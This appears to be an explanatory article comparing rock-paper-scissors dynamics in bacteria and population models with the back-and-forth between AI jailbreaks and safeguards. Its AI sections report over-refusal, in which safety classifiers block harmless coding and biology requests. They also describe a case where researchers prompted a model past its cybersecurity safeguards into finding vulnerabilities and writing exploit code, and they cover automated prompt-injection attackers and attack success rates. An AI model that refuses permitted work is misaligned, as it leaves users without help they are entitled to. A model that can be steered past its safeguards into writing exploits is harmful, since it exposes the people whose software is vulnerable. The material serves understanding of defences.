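# Rock-paper-scissors dynamics and the race between jailbreaks and safeguards

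## What is rock-paper-scissors competition, and why compare it with jailbreaks?

Rock-paper-scissors competition is competition among three types in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ecologists call this cyclic dominance. It interests them because it offers one answer to the old question of why the best competitor in a habitat does not push out all the others: when every type loses to another, there is no best competitor.

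The contest over the security of AI language models looks a little like rock-paper-scissors competition. Users find inputs that get a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The developer blocks those inputs, and users find others. Ecologists have worked out when three cyclic competitors all survive and when two of them die out. Their findings could help us understand attacks on AI models if the two contests are similar enough.

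### A loop of three bacteria

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so how good a move is depends on what the opponent plays. In most contests, we can rank the competitors. If Anna reliably beats Ben at chess and Ben reliably beats Carl, Anna will nearly always beat Carl too. Rock, paper and scissors can't be ranked this way because they beat each other in a cycle, a pattern called cyclic dominance.

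Rock-paper-scissors competition occurs in nature. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) lists as examples the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards, marine organisms that overgrow one another on the seabed, and competition among microbes. It seems rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread among microbes, according to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (Kuhn, Junier and colleagues, 2023).

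The standard example is a trio of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The producer strain makes a colicin, a protein that kills other *E. coli*. The sensitive strain has no protection against it. The resistant strain makes no toxin but survives it. Each beats the next for a definite reason:

- The producer beats the sensitive strain by killing it. When Kuhn and colleagues added filtered liquid from a producer culture to sensitive cells, the number of living cells fell by more than 40% in half an hour.
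- The resistant strain beats the producer by outgrowing it. The toxin does the resistant cells no harm, and they do not pay for making it. The price is considerable: *Spatial structure* (2026), a review of research on microbial communities, mentions both the energy that goes into the toxin and the fact that cells often burst when they release it.
- The sensitive strain beats the resistant one, again by outgrowing it. Colicins enter a cell through surface proteins that the cell also needs for taking up food. Resistant bacteria typically have altered versions of those proteins, which keep the toxin out and slow growth as well.

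In all three nutrient media that Kuhn and colleagues tested, the sensitive strain grew fastest, the resistant strain second fastest and the producer slowest. The toxin turns this growth ranking into a cycle because it lets the producer, the slowest grower, beat the sensitive strain, the fastest.

A loop of this kind describes what happens when two strains meet, which isn't enough to predict what happens when all three live together. The same team put equal numbers of the three strains into small 3D-printed chambers and followed them for 14 days, under six combinations of nutrients and flow. Although the strains met the conditions for cyclic dominance, the team saw no clear cycles and no long-term coexistence of all three. In the medium richest in amino acids, the producer made up more than 80% of the population from the first day, and the other two survived as minorities. In the poorest medium,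 the producer never rose above 10%. The team's simulations suggested that this was likely because the toxin spread too fast through the liquid. Stanford University reported that an earlier experiment, in petri dishes and flasks, also found that the loop alone was not enough to preserve all three strains, because thorough mixing destroyed the diversity.

### Strategies that spread when they work

Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973, can describe competition among bacteria even though bacteria do not choose their moves. It treats a strategy as a type that an individual is born with and keeps. A strategy's share of the population grows when the individuals carrying it do better than average.

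This rule is usually written as the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(f − f̄), where x is the share of one type, f is the average payoff to that type, and f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Half of the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors, and players meet at random. Paper wins half its encounters and loses a quarter, so its average payoff is +¼. Scissors wins a quarter and loses half, so its average payoff is −¼. Rock's average payoff is 0, as is the population's. Paper therefore spreads, scissors declines, and rock's share is momentarily steady. Rock then starts to decline too, because it meets more paper and fewer scissors. Once paper outnumbers rock, scissors wins more often than it loses and starts to spread.

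No one plans this competition. The types could be living things or any practices that people copy when they work and drop when they fail. A trick for getting around an AI model's restrictions, passed from one user to another, might be one such type.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it in steps. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt. The model answers the new prompt, and a human or automated judge checks whether the answer fulfils the original request. If it does, the jailbreak has succeeded. The judge needs the original request because the new prompt may disguise it beyond recognition.

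Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone hides an instruction in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

A safeguard is anything that blocks such inputs or the resulting outputs. Xu and colleagues sort safeguards by where they act: on the prompt before it reaches the model, in the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, in the model's training, while the model writes its answer, or on the finished answer. Many developers use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block messages that look dangerous. A patch is a change to a safeguard made to stop a known attack.

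A case from June 2026 shows all of these. The AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its cybersecurity safeguards. It then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put the model under export controls on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the patch, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing very dangerous, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

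### Counting successes and mistakes

The most common measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of tries, which means little unless you know what counts as a try. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports success both per test scenario and per individual attempt. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mostly by prompt injection. Against GPT-5.1, it found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Against the later GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of its direct prompt injection attempts succeeded. Attackers can try again, so even this low rate can add up to a substantial risk. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, a thousand of them at 0.05% each would give about a 39% chance of at least one success.

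Other testers set a stricter standard for success or measure how long it takes to break a model. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifier system, testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. An attack counted only if it drew out answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give, and none did. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how long the team took to break a model. One model took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The metric is rough, as Davies said, but unlike a success rate, it reflects how much work a successful attack takes.

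People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. In June 2026, a well-known hacker announced that he had extracted information on explosives and other sensitive topics from Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

Any of these measures would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Xu and colleagues warn that a trivial defence can appear robust by always producing safe-looking but useless answers. It is therefore also necessary to count false refusals, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation of the system. (The match with OpenAI's 0.05% is a coincidence.) The refusal rate includes deserved refusals, so the rate of false refusals must be lower.

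Developers accept some false refusals on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing useful. A wide margin annoys people doing ordinary work, and Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers should allow tasks such as debugging and log analysis. Developers can also narrow the margin. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a less capable model.

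Resistance protects a bacterium from toxin but slows its growth, so it is a net benefit only when toxin is present. A strict safeguard similarly protects a model but makes it less useful. This is only an analogy, but it is a better one than noting that both contests go back and forth.

### Why the comparison tempts people

Most people first notice the back-and-forth, in which an attack works, a patch stops it, and another attack appears. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The same class succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has kept finding new threats as it trains stronger attackers. Anthropic has likewise written that as models became more robust, jailbreaks shifted to previously unidentified weaknesses. Davies, who had watched the exchange for two years by then, said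 in his talk that his team had answered every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks.

A contest in which every move has an answer and no move is final could be like rock-paper-scissors or like an ordinary arms race, where each side simply gets better. It is like rock-paper-scissors only if some old move becomes good again. Davies expected attacks to grow more complex over time, which sounds more like an arms race.

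No published study appears to have applied to jailbreaks the spatial models that ecologists use to explain how local interaction can keep three types alive. Two papers come closest. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM* (2025) treats jailbreaking as a game between an attacker and a defender who tries to block attacks in advance, but it includes no evolving populations or spatial structure. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) finds rock-paper-scissors triples, but among programs that language models wrote to fight one another in Core War, an old programming game. Any claim that spiral waves or local mixing matter for jailbreaks is for now an untested analogy.

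### What would it mean for jailbreaks to "coexist"?

In ecology, "coexistence" has one clear meaning, which is that all the types are still present after a long time. Applied to AI security, it could mean at least three things that are easy to confuse.

It could mean that several safeguards stay in use, which they do by design. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards at every stage from training to monitoring (defence in depth), so that the failure of one does less damage. This variety needs no ecological explanation. A company keeps its classifiers and its refusal training because both help, and neither has to replace the other.

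For jailbreaks, rock-paper-scissors competition could mean that several families of attack stay in use. Xu and colleagues distinguish seven families, including attacks that use a second language model to write the prompts and attacks that steer a conversation gradually over many turns. Five of the seven include a method published in 2025, but this is evidence of what researchers publish and only loose evidence of what attackers do.

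It could also mean that successful attacks never end. This is the meaning that worries people, and the evidence for it so far is fairly strong. Davies's team had broken every model it tried, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

The variety of attacks and their success don't always go together. A developer might run five kinds of safeguard, face all seven families of attack and block them all. Or a single family of attack might keep working forever. The difference is hard to see in bacteria, because a strain that stops winning anywhere soon disappears. But a jailbreak that has stopped working takes almost no effort to try again, so people may keep trying it for years.

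Ecologists and defenders also want different outcomes. Ecologists usually welcome coexistence because they hope to prevent the loss of species, while a defender wants every working jailbreak to disappear. The equivalent of a condition that keeps all three strains alive on a petri dish would be bad for a security team if it kept a working attack in use.

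## When do three cyclic competitors coexist in a well-mixed population?

As the experiments with bacteria showed, cyclic dominance alone does not keep three competitors alive. Coexistence also depends on how much a loser loses compared with what the winner gains, how large the population is, and whether individuals can change type.

The models in this section describe a well-mixed population, in which any individual can meet any other. A shaken flask comes close to this, unlike a petri dish, where bacteria meet only their neighbours.

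### What a win pays and what a loss costs

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that their shares of the population are x, y and z. A win pays a, a loss costs b, and a draw pays nothing. An individual of type A meets a B with probability y and a C with probability z, so its average payoff is ay − bz. The replicator equation for A's share is then

dx/dt = x(ay − bz − f̄), with f̄ = (a − b)(xy + yz + zx).

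Here f̄ is again the population's average payoff, and the equations for B and C have the same form. If each type makes up a third of the population, all three earn the same payoff and their shares stay constant. Whether they coexist depends on what happens after something disturbs this balance.

Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, answers it by following the product of the three shares, xyz. The product is 1/27 at balance, its highest possible value, and zero when any type is missing, so it shows how close the population is to losing a type. It changes at the rate

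d(xyz)/dt = ½(a − b) · xyz · [(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²].

The squares are never negative, so the direction of change depends only on whether a or b is larger.

- If a is larger than b, the product rises until the shares are equal. The population spirals back to balance, and all three types coexist.
- If a equals b, the product never changes. The shares go round and round on a closed orbit, and the starting point alone determines how wide the orbit is.
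- If b is larger than a, the product keeps falling. The population spirals outward, and each type in turn comes closer to disappearing.

When a population is nearly all A, type B loses almost every encounter and declines at a rate of about b. Meanwhile, C spreads and takes over. B then wins almost every encounter but grows back at a rate of only about a. If b is larger than a, B takes longer to recover than it spent declining, and in the meantime another type falls even further.

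*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives a theorem by Christopher Zeeman that covers payoffs that differ from pair to pair. In effect, the population returns to a balance if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses, though the shares at that balance may be unequal. The three competitors can therefore coexist even if the loser in one pairing loses more than the winner gains, as long as the other two pairings make up for it.

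Sigmund gives a biological example of each outcome. The three kinds of male side-blotched lizard coexist stably, but when three *E. coli* strains compete in the laboratory, only one survives.

### The May-Leonard model

In the payoff game, the three shares always add up to one, so one type's loss is immediately another's gain. Robert May and Warren Leonard published a model in 1975 in which the total population can change. Szolnoki and colleagues describe a version with a fixed number of sites, each either empty or home to one individual. Two things can happen:

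- When A meets B, it removes B at rate p and leaves B's site empty. B does the same to C, and C to A.
- When an individual of any type meets an empty site, it reproduces into it at rate q.

Let x, y and z now be the fractions of all sites that the three types occupy, and let e be the fraction that is empty. The equation for A is

dx/dt = x(qe − pz).

A grows by filling empty sites and shrinks as C removes it. When these effects balance, each type occupies a fraction q/(p + 3q) of the sites. If p and q are both 1, each type occupies a quarter of the sites, and the last quarter is empty.

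This balance is unstable. When an A individual removes a B individual, B dies, but A gains only a vacancy that any type can fill, including C, which beats A. The 2017 review *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems* likens the model to a rock-paper-scissors game in which the loser loses more than the winner gains.

As the population moves away from balance, it becomes almost entirely A. A few Cs remain, and A cannot harm them. They spread very slowly at first, because there are hardly any empty sites to fill, and then fast, until nearly the whole population is C. B then takes over, followed by A again. Mathematicians call this path a heteroclinic cycle because it links several different resting states, here the three single-type populations.

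Each time round the cycle, the population passes closer to the single-type states and stays near them longer. The payoff game has the same kind of cycle when the payoff b subtracted by a loss is larger than the payoff a added by a win. A type declines at rate b and recovers at rate a, so each stay lasts about b/a times as long as the one before. If b is twice a, the stays double in length each time, and ten stays later they are about a thousand times longer, so an observer during one of them would think the contest was over.

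May and Leonard wrote that "biologically, the behavior" of their model "is nonsense", as quoted by Barendregt and Thomas (2021) in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*. In the equations, a type can shrink to a billionth of the population and recover, but in a population of a thousand animals, a type with a share below one thousandth is extinct. May and Leonard concluded that in a real population only one type would remain after a few cycles.

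### Why chance finishes the job

The outward spiral makes extinction unsurprising. But chance also destroys coexistence when a equals b and the equations have the shares circling forever.

*Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2006) studies this case in a population of fixed size N. At each step, the model picks two individuals at random. If one beats the other, a copy of the winner can replace the loser. This replacement model is also called the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model. When N is very large and all three types win at the same rate, it follows the replicator equation with a = b.

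When N is finite, the population still circles the balance point, but chance moves it slightly inward or outward at every step. Nothing pulls it back to its original orbit, so these moves add up to a random walk across the orbits. Eventually one type dies out and cannot return. One of the two remaining types beats the other, so a second extinction soon follows.

Chance also has a slight bias towards extinction. If there are ten individuals of each type, the product of their numbers is 1,000. Whichever type wins the first encounter, the numbers become 11, 10 and 9, and the product falls to 990. *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (Dobrinevski and Frey, 2010) calculates that, over the whole process, the product of the shares shrinks on average at a rate of 3/N, where N is the population size. The effect is weaker in larger populations but never vanishes.

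This is why the time to extinction grows in proportion to N. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated a mean of about 0.62N time units for populations that start at the balance point. Each individual reacts about once per time unit. A population of 1,000 would last about 620 units, which is fewer than 60 trips around the balance point, because each trip takes about 11 units at first and longer as the orbit widens. The team also simulated populations of 100, 200 and 500. When they divided the elapsed time by N, the extinction probabilities for all three sizes fell on the same curve.

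The other two cases of the payoff game have very different timescales. According to Dobrinevski and Frey, when the population tends to return to balance, the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with N. Extinction then requires an extremely unlikely series of chance events, so in a large population the three types coexist in practice.

When the dynamics spiral outward, two of the three types die out, but researchers give different answers for how long this takes. Szolnoki and colleagues report that the mean extinction time in the May-Leonard model is of order N, the population size. In Dobrinevski and Frey's classification, it grows only with the logarithm of N when coexistence is unstable. If the population grew from a thousand to a million, the time would increase a thousandfold on the first account and double on the second.

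Whether the last type survives depends on details that the equations leave out. Barendregt and Thomas built two finite versions of the May-Leonard model with the same average behaviour. In one, individuals could die without meeting a competitor, and they proved that all three types must eventually go extinct. In a sample run with room for about 30 individuals of a single type, the whole population was extinct by time 200. In the other version, individuals died only through competition, and the last type survived forever.

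### Why the weakest often survives

If the three types in the replacement model win at equal rates, each has a one-in-three chance of being the survivor. If the rates differ and the population is large, the type that wins slowest usually has the best chance.

Suppose that A replaces B at rate 0.2, while B replaces C and C replaces A at rate 0.4. A is the weakest type, in that it replaces its victim most slowly. But this leaves more Bs alive to replace C, the only type that beats A. At equilibrium, A and B each make up 40% of the population and C only 20%, so C is the most likely to die out first. If it does, A slowly replaces B until only A remains.

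Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, simulated this contest 10,000 times for each set of rates. In populations above about 100, the weakest type was usually the survivor, and its chance of surviving approached certainty as the population grew. Below about 20, the type that took part in the fewest encounters was the most likely to survive. With one individual of each type, for example, the first replacement determines which type survives. At the rates above, A and B each have a 40% chance of surviving and C has a 20% chance, so A's weakness gives it no advantage over B.

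Berr and colleagues also compared their rule with an earlier experiment on *E. coli*, in which the toxin kills quickly but the other two wins in the loop depend on small differences in growth. From the measured growth rates, they worked out that the resistant strain was the weakest of the three. That strain survived in well-mixed flasks, as their rule predicts, but this is only one match. In the richest medium of the later chamber experiment, the producer dominated instead.

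The rule also applies only to loops of exactly three types. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) gives a more general maxim, that the prey of the prey of the weakest is the least likely to survive. In a loop of three, that type is also the weakest type's enemy, so its extinction makes the weakest type safe. In a loop of four, the enemy is a different type and can survive that extinction. The 2017 review adds that the rule generally fails when outside conditions make the rates fluctuate.

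### What happens when individuals can switch

The models so far assume that individuals never change type and that a type never returns once it has disappeared, but neither has to be true. *E. coli* can mutate from one strain to another, and side-blotched lizards can change throat colour. People switch much more easily. Someone whose usual jailbreak stops working can try another the same day, including one that everybody else has given up. No one has shown that jailbreak methods compete in a loop, but if they do, a model of them should include switching.

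To add switching to the May-Leonard model, let each individual change into each of the other two types at rate m. The equation for A becomes

dx/dt = x(qe − pz) + m(y + z − 2x).

The new term takes individuals from common types and gives them to rare ones. It does not affect the densities at balance, because there each type gains as many individuals as it loses. It does affect what happens after a disturbance. Near balance, removal makes a small departure grow at a rate of ps/2, where s = q/(p + 3q) is the density of each type. Switching makes it shrink at a rate of 3m. The two effects cancel when

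m = pq/(6(p + 3q)).

If p and q are both 1, each type has a density of 1/4 at balance. Removal makes departures from this balance grow at a rate of 1/8, and the threshold for m is 1/24, or about 0.042. The shares settle back to a stable mixture if m is above the threshold and oscillate in a steady cycle, called a limit cycle, if it is below. Unlike the closed orbits of the replacement model, a limit cycle does not depend on where the population started, and a disturbed population returns to the same cycle.

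At a rate of 1/24 for each of the two other types, an individual switches about once every 12 units of time. Near the threshold, a full cycle of the three types takes about 29 units, so an individual switches more than twice per cycle. Bacteria normally mutate far less often than that, but people choosing among known tricks could plausibly switch that often.

Much less switching is enough to replace the ever-slower heteroclinic cycle with a regular one. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) gives an example from the payoff game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1.225. The threshold there is (b − 1)/18, or 0.0125. At a switching rate of 0.001, each type still swung from almost nothing to almost the whole population, but the swings were regular and much faster than with no switching. At 0.01 the shares oscillated around one third with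 a period of about 10, and at 0.02 the oscillations died away.

In a finite population, switching also means that no extinction has to be permanent. If chance wipes out every A, a B or a C can still turn into one. Barendregt and Thomas found a similar result in a model of the nerve cells that control feeding in a sea slug. Three pools of cells take turns being active, and each cell has a small chance of switching on by itself. No pool stayed silent permanently, and the average cycle length remained finite.

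This kind of switching only moves individuals among the three existing types. A new type could break the loop.

Chance still matters when switching is frequent. Mobilia found that random births and deaths can keep the shares of a finite population swinging widely and irregularly, even where the equations predict that the swings die out. Seeing three types rise and fall in turn is therefore not enough to tell whether their balance is unstable or is stable but repeatedly disturbed by chance.

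## How does space keep all three types alive, and when do spiral waves break up?

When individuals on a surface meet only their neighbours, a type can disappear from one spot while spreading in another, so local losses don't necessarily lead to extinction. Experiments with bacteria partly support this idea. In models, a little movement is enough to undo the protection.

### The same bacteria on plates and in flasks

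Biologists at Stanford and Yale tested this idea in the petri-dish and flask experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2002, using producer, sensitive and resistant strains of *E. coli*. They grew the strains together in three environments for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, and ran the experiment three times in each environment.

- **Flask:** The bacteria grew in shaken liquid. Every 24 hours, the team moved a small sample to fresh liquid.
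- **Static plate:** The team placed droplets of the pure strains on a petri dish at 31 points, choosing the strain for each point at random. Every 24 hours they pressed the dish onto sterile velvet and then pressed a fresh dish onto the same velvet. This worked like a rubber stamp, so each new dish started with the layout of the old one.
- **Mixed plate:** The team followed the same procedure but pressed the old dish onto the velvet four times at different angles, which scrambled the layout.

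On the static plate, all three strains stayed abundant. In the flask, the sensitive strain and the producer became too rare to detect, and only the resistant strain remained. The mixed plate gave almost the same result as the flask. The comparison between the two plates matters most, because the bacteria grew on the same solid surface and the only difference was that those on the mixed plate lost their neighbours every day.

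The strains on the static plate invaded one another's patches. Photographs show the resistant strain advancing into the producer's patches, and the producer advancing into the sensitive strain's. The team could not see the sensitive strain advancing into the resistant one, because the two grew equally densely. They inferred that it did because the sensitive strain did not steadily decline.

The team stopped the experiment after a week, which is a short test of coexistence, because sensitive cells had begun to mutate into new resistant ones, which their model did not allow for. In their simulations on a 250-by-250 grid, the three strains often coexisted for at least 10,000 population turnovers when each cell interacted only with its eight nearest neighbours. Even then, coexistence could fail if producing toxin or being resistant reduced fitness too much or too little. When cells could interact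 across the whole grid, the producer's toxin reached every sensitive cell, the sensitive strain died out, and the resistant strain then outgrew the producer.

### Bacteria that moved between mice

In a 2004 study, two Yale researchers looked for the same loop in living animals. They gave mice an antibiotic to clear out competing gut bacteria, then gave each mouse one of the three strains. They put three mice in each cage, one carrying each strain, and used droppings to track which strain dominated each mouse's gut. They tested two toxins, using 12 cages for each.

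With one of the toxins, the dominant strain in most of the mice changed repeatedly over 12 weeks. On average, each strain displaced the one it beats in the laboratory. Each mouse nearly always had a single dominant strain, so a cage was like a grid with only three sites.

The data suggest that migration between the mice delayed the loss of diversity in this experiment, a weaker claim than Szolnoki and colleagues' statement that it preserved diversity. Diversity disappeared quickly from individual mice, more slowly from cages and most slowly from the whole set of cages. By the seventh week, the producer of that toxin had gone from all but two cages. The researchers thought that three mice to a cage were too few, and that wild mice, which live in groups of 5 to 100, would give the strains more separate populations to move between.

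Together, the experiments suggest that a little movement can help keep all three types alive, because migrants can bring back a type that has died out in one small population. But too much movement can do harm by turning many small populations into one large one.

### How much movement is too much

In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) looked for the point at which movement becomes harmful. They put the May-Leonard model on a square grid with opposite edges joined. At each step, the simulation picks an individual and one of its four neighbouring sites at random. As before, the individual can remove a neighbour it beats, at rate p (selection), or reproduce into an empty site, at rate q. It can now also move, at rate e, by swapping places with its neighbour or entering the site if it is empty.

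In this section, e stands for the swap rate, not the fraction of empty sites as in the previous section. The unit of time is a generation, in which each individual reacts once on average.

The swap rate alone does not show how far individuals travel relative to the size of the population. For this, the team defined the mobility

M = 2e/N,

where N is the number of sites. The formula comes from the theory of random walks. An individual starts about e swaps per generation, and its neighbours start about e more that involve it, so it takes roughly 2e steps. In a random walk, the average squared distance from the starting point equals the number of steps. The individual therefore explores an area of about 2e sites, which is a fraction 2e/N of the whole grid.

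The team set p and q to 1, scattered the three types at random over grids ranging from 20 by 20 to 200 by 200 sites, and ran each simulation for N generations. They chose this length because the replacement model, whose balance is neutral, loses two types in a time proportional to N. If all three types usually last longer than that, and last longer still on bigger grids, it is reasonable to call their coexistence stable.

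As the grid grew, the probability of losing two types fell towards zero when mobility was below a critical value of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ and rose towards one when mobility was above it. Above the critical value, which type survived was random.

A grid of 200 by 200 has 40,000 sites, so the critical swap rate is

e = MN/2 = 0.00045 × 40,000/2 = 9,

or between 8 and 10 given the uncertainty. At this rate, nine of every eleven attempted events are swaps. That sounds like thorough stirring, but an individual takes only about 18 steps per generation and typically ends up about four sites from where it started, on a grid 200 sites wide. Coexistence can fail long before individuals move freely across the whole population.

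All three types can survive the same swap rate on a larger grid. With 1,000 sites to a side, a swap rate of 9 gives a mobility 1/25 of the critical value, and the critical swap rate is about 225.

Reichenbach and colleagues also calculated that, for real bacteria in a petri dish 10 centimetres across with about ten generations a day, the critical mobility is about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second, so the model predicts that two of the three strains would die out. Firmer agar slows the bacteria, so the team proposed testing the prediction by growing the three strains on agar of different firmness.

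### Why the types form spirals

Below the critical mobility, the three types form rotating spirals. Around a point where regions of A, B and C meet in clockwise order, A advances into B, B into C and C into A, so all three boundaries rotate clockwise. Away from the point, a boundary has farther to travel in each turn, so it lags and bends into a spiral arm. Each spot on the grid passes from A to C to B and back to A, as in the cycle of a well-mixed population, but different spots are at different stages.

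*Spirals and heteroclinic cycles in a spatially extended Rock-Paper-Scissors model* (Postlethwaite and Rucklidge, 2016) found that the centre of a spiral sets its rotation speed. The three types persist there at nearly the same densities as at the equilibrium of the well-mixed model, even though that equilibrium is unstable when the types are well mixed.

Their results also give the time one turn takes, which is about 10.9(3 + p)/(p + 2z) generations if q is 1. Here z is now the rate at which a winner replaces a loser directly, without leaving an empty site. For p = 1 and z = 0, one turn takes about 44 generations, compared with about 29 for a small oscillation in a well-mixed population.

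The wavelength, the distance from one arm to the next arm of the same type, grows with the square root of the mobility M, so quadrupling M doubles the wavelength. This is because the rates of selection and reproduction fix how long a turn takes, and in a fixed time a random walker covers a distance proportional to the square root of its mobility.

There is a critical mobility because the spirals grow as the mobility M increases, until they no longer fit in the available area and two types die out. Reichenbach and colleagues found that the critical wavelength, relative to the width of the grid, is the same for all rates of selection and reproduction. The critical mobility does depend on those rates, because they also affect the wavelength.

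The spirals also need enough individuals to be visible. In a follow-up paper, *Self-Organization of Mobile Populations in Cyclic Competition*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2008) held mobility at about a tenth of the critical value and changed the size of the grid. They saw only irregular clusters on grids with 100 sites to a side, but regular spirals on grids with 300 to 500. All three types coexisted in both cases, even without clear spirals on the smaller grids.

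### An equation for the spirals

To work out when spirals are stable, researchers use the complex Ginzburg-Landau equation, which physicists also apply to superconductors and liquid crystals. For each place, it follows one complex number, W. The size of W measures how far the local mixture is from balance, and its angle gives the stage of the cycle. In suitably scaled units of time and distance, the equation is

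∂W/∂t = δ∇²W + W − (1 + ic)|W|²W.

The first term on the right represents movement, which evens out differences between neighbouring places. The second makes small departures from balance grow. The real part of the last term stops this growth once W reaches a size of 1, and the imaginary part makes the pace of the local cycle depend on the size of the oscillation. The parameter c measures the strength of this dependence.

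The size of the oscillation varies within a spiral, from almost zero at the centre to nearly 1 in the arms, so c affects the whole pattern. Szczesny, Mobilia and Rucklidge (2012), in *When does cyclic dominance lead to stable spiral waves?*, derived it from the rates of the cyclic model:

c = [12z(6q − p)(p + z) + p²(24q − p)] / [3√3 · p(6q + p)(p + 2z)].

The model divides the population into well-mixed patches and lets individuals move between neighbouring patches and switch from one type to another. It has four regimes, depending on the value of c. The examples below use p = q = 1.

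| Value of c | What happens to the spirals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.845 | Spirals collide and cancel out (spiral annihilation) | z = 0, c ≈ 0.63 |
| 0.845 to 1.25 | Spirals are stable (bound state) | z = 0.6, c ≈ 1.01 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 | Arms break up away from the centre (Eckhaus instability) | z = 1.2, c ≈ 1.47 |
| Above 1.75 | Arms cannot form (absolute instability) | z = 1.8, c ≈ 1.94 |

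For these rates, the formula gives stable spirals when z is between about 0.37 and 0.92, so direct replacement must be neither too rare nor too common.

The review by Szolnoki and colleagues misprints the formula for c, with p + q where the original has p + z. For z = 0.6, the misprint changes c only from 1.01 to 1.19, and the spirals are stable either way. For z = 1.8, it gives 1.43, which would mean that arms form and then break up, but the review's own picture for that rate shows no arms. The original formula appears again in two later papers, *Characterization of spiraling patterns in spatial rock-paper-scissors games* (Szczesny, Mobilia and Rucklidge, 2014) and *The Influence of Mobility Rate on Spiral Waves in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games* (Mobilia, Rucklidge and Szczesny, 2016).

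The 2014 paper also explains why arms break up at higher values of c. Far from the centre, a spiral arm looks like a series of parallel waves, W = R·exp(i(kx − ωt)), where R is the height of the waves and k increases as they get closer together. Putting this into the equation gives R² = 1 − δk², so closely spaced waves are also lower. A small disturbance to the waves will grow if

R² < 2(1 + c²)/(3 + 2c²).

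When c is 1, the right-hand side is 0.8. Szczesny and colleagues measured R² at about 0.90 in their simulated spirals, which is above this limit, so disturbances die away. When c is 1.5, the limit is about 0.87, but the waves are closer together and R² is only 0.79. Disturbances then grow as they travel outwards, until the arms break into a tangle of smaller spirals. When c is above 1.75, disturbances spread faster than the waves can carry them away from the centre, which stops the arms from forming.

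### When spirals disappear but the types survive

Reichenbach and colleagues found that two of the three types die out when the spirals outgrow the grid. However, spirals can also disappear in other ways without any type dying out.

In the spiral annihilation regime, spirals that rotate in opposite directions meet and cancel out. Szczesny and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 128 by 128 patches, each with room for 64 individuals. After the last spirals vanished, the whole grid moved in step, and each type dominated in turn without any going extinct. Their model includes switching between types, so a type that died out could have returned.

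The types can also coexist for a long time on a two-dimensional grid without forming spirals when winners replace losers directly and never leave an empty site. The bacteria on the static plates also coexisted in irregular patches.

The break-up of spirals can even help all three types coexist, because smaller patterns are less likely to outgrow the area. In simulations described by Szolnoki and colleagues, with q at 1 and mobility at about a ninth of the critical value, large spirals broke up when p rose above 2.3, because selection left so many empty sites around their centres that small spirals could form there.

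The starting layout also matters, because modellers can arrange the three types to form spirals with several arms, which can persist at higher mobilities than single-armed spirals. The critical mobility of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ applies to populations that start from a random layout with p and q equal to 1, and it can differ in other cases of cyclic competition.

### Where the equation becomes unreliable

The equation is most accurate when individuals switch type at a rate just below the threshold where the balance becomes stable, which is about 0.042 when p = q = 1. Near this threshold, local oscillations are small and regular, as assumed in the derivation.

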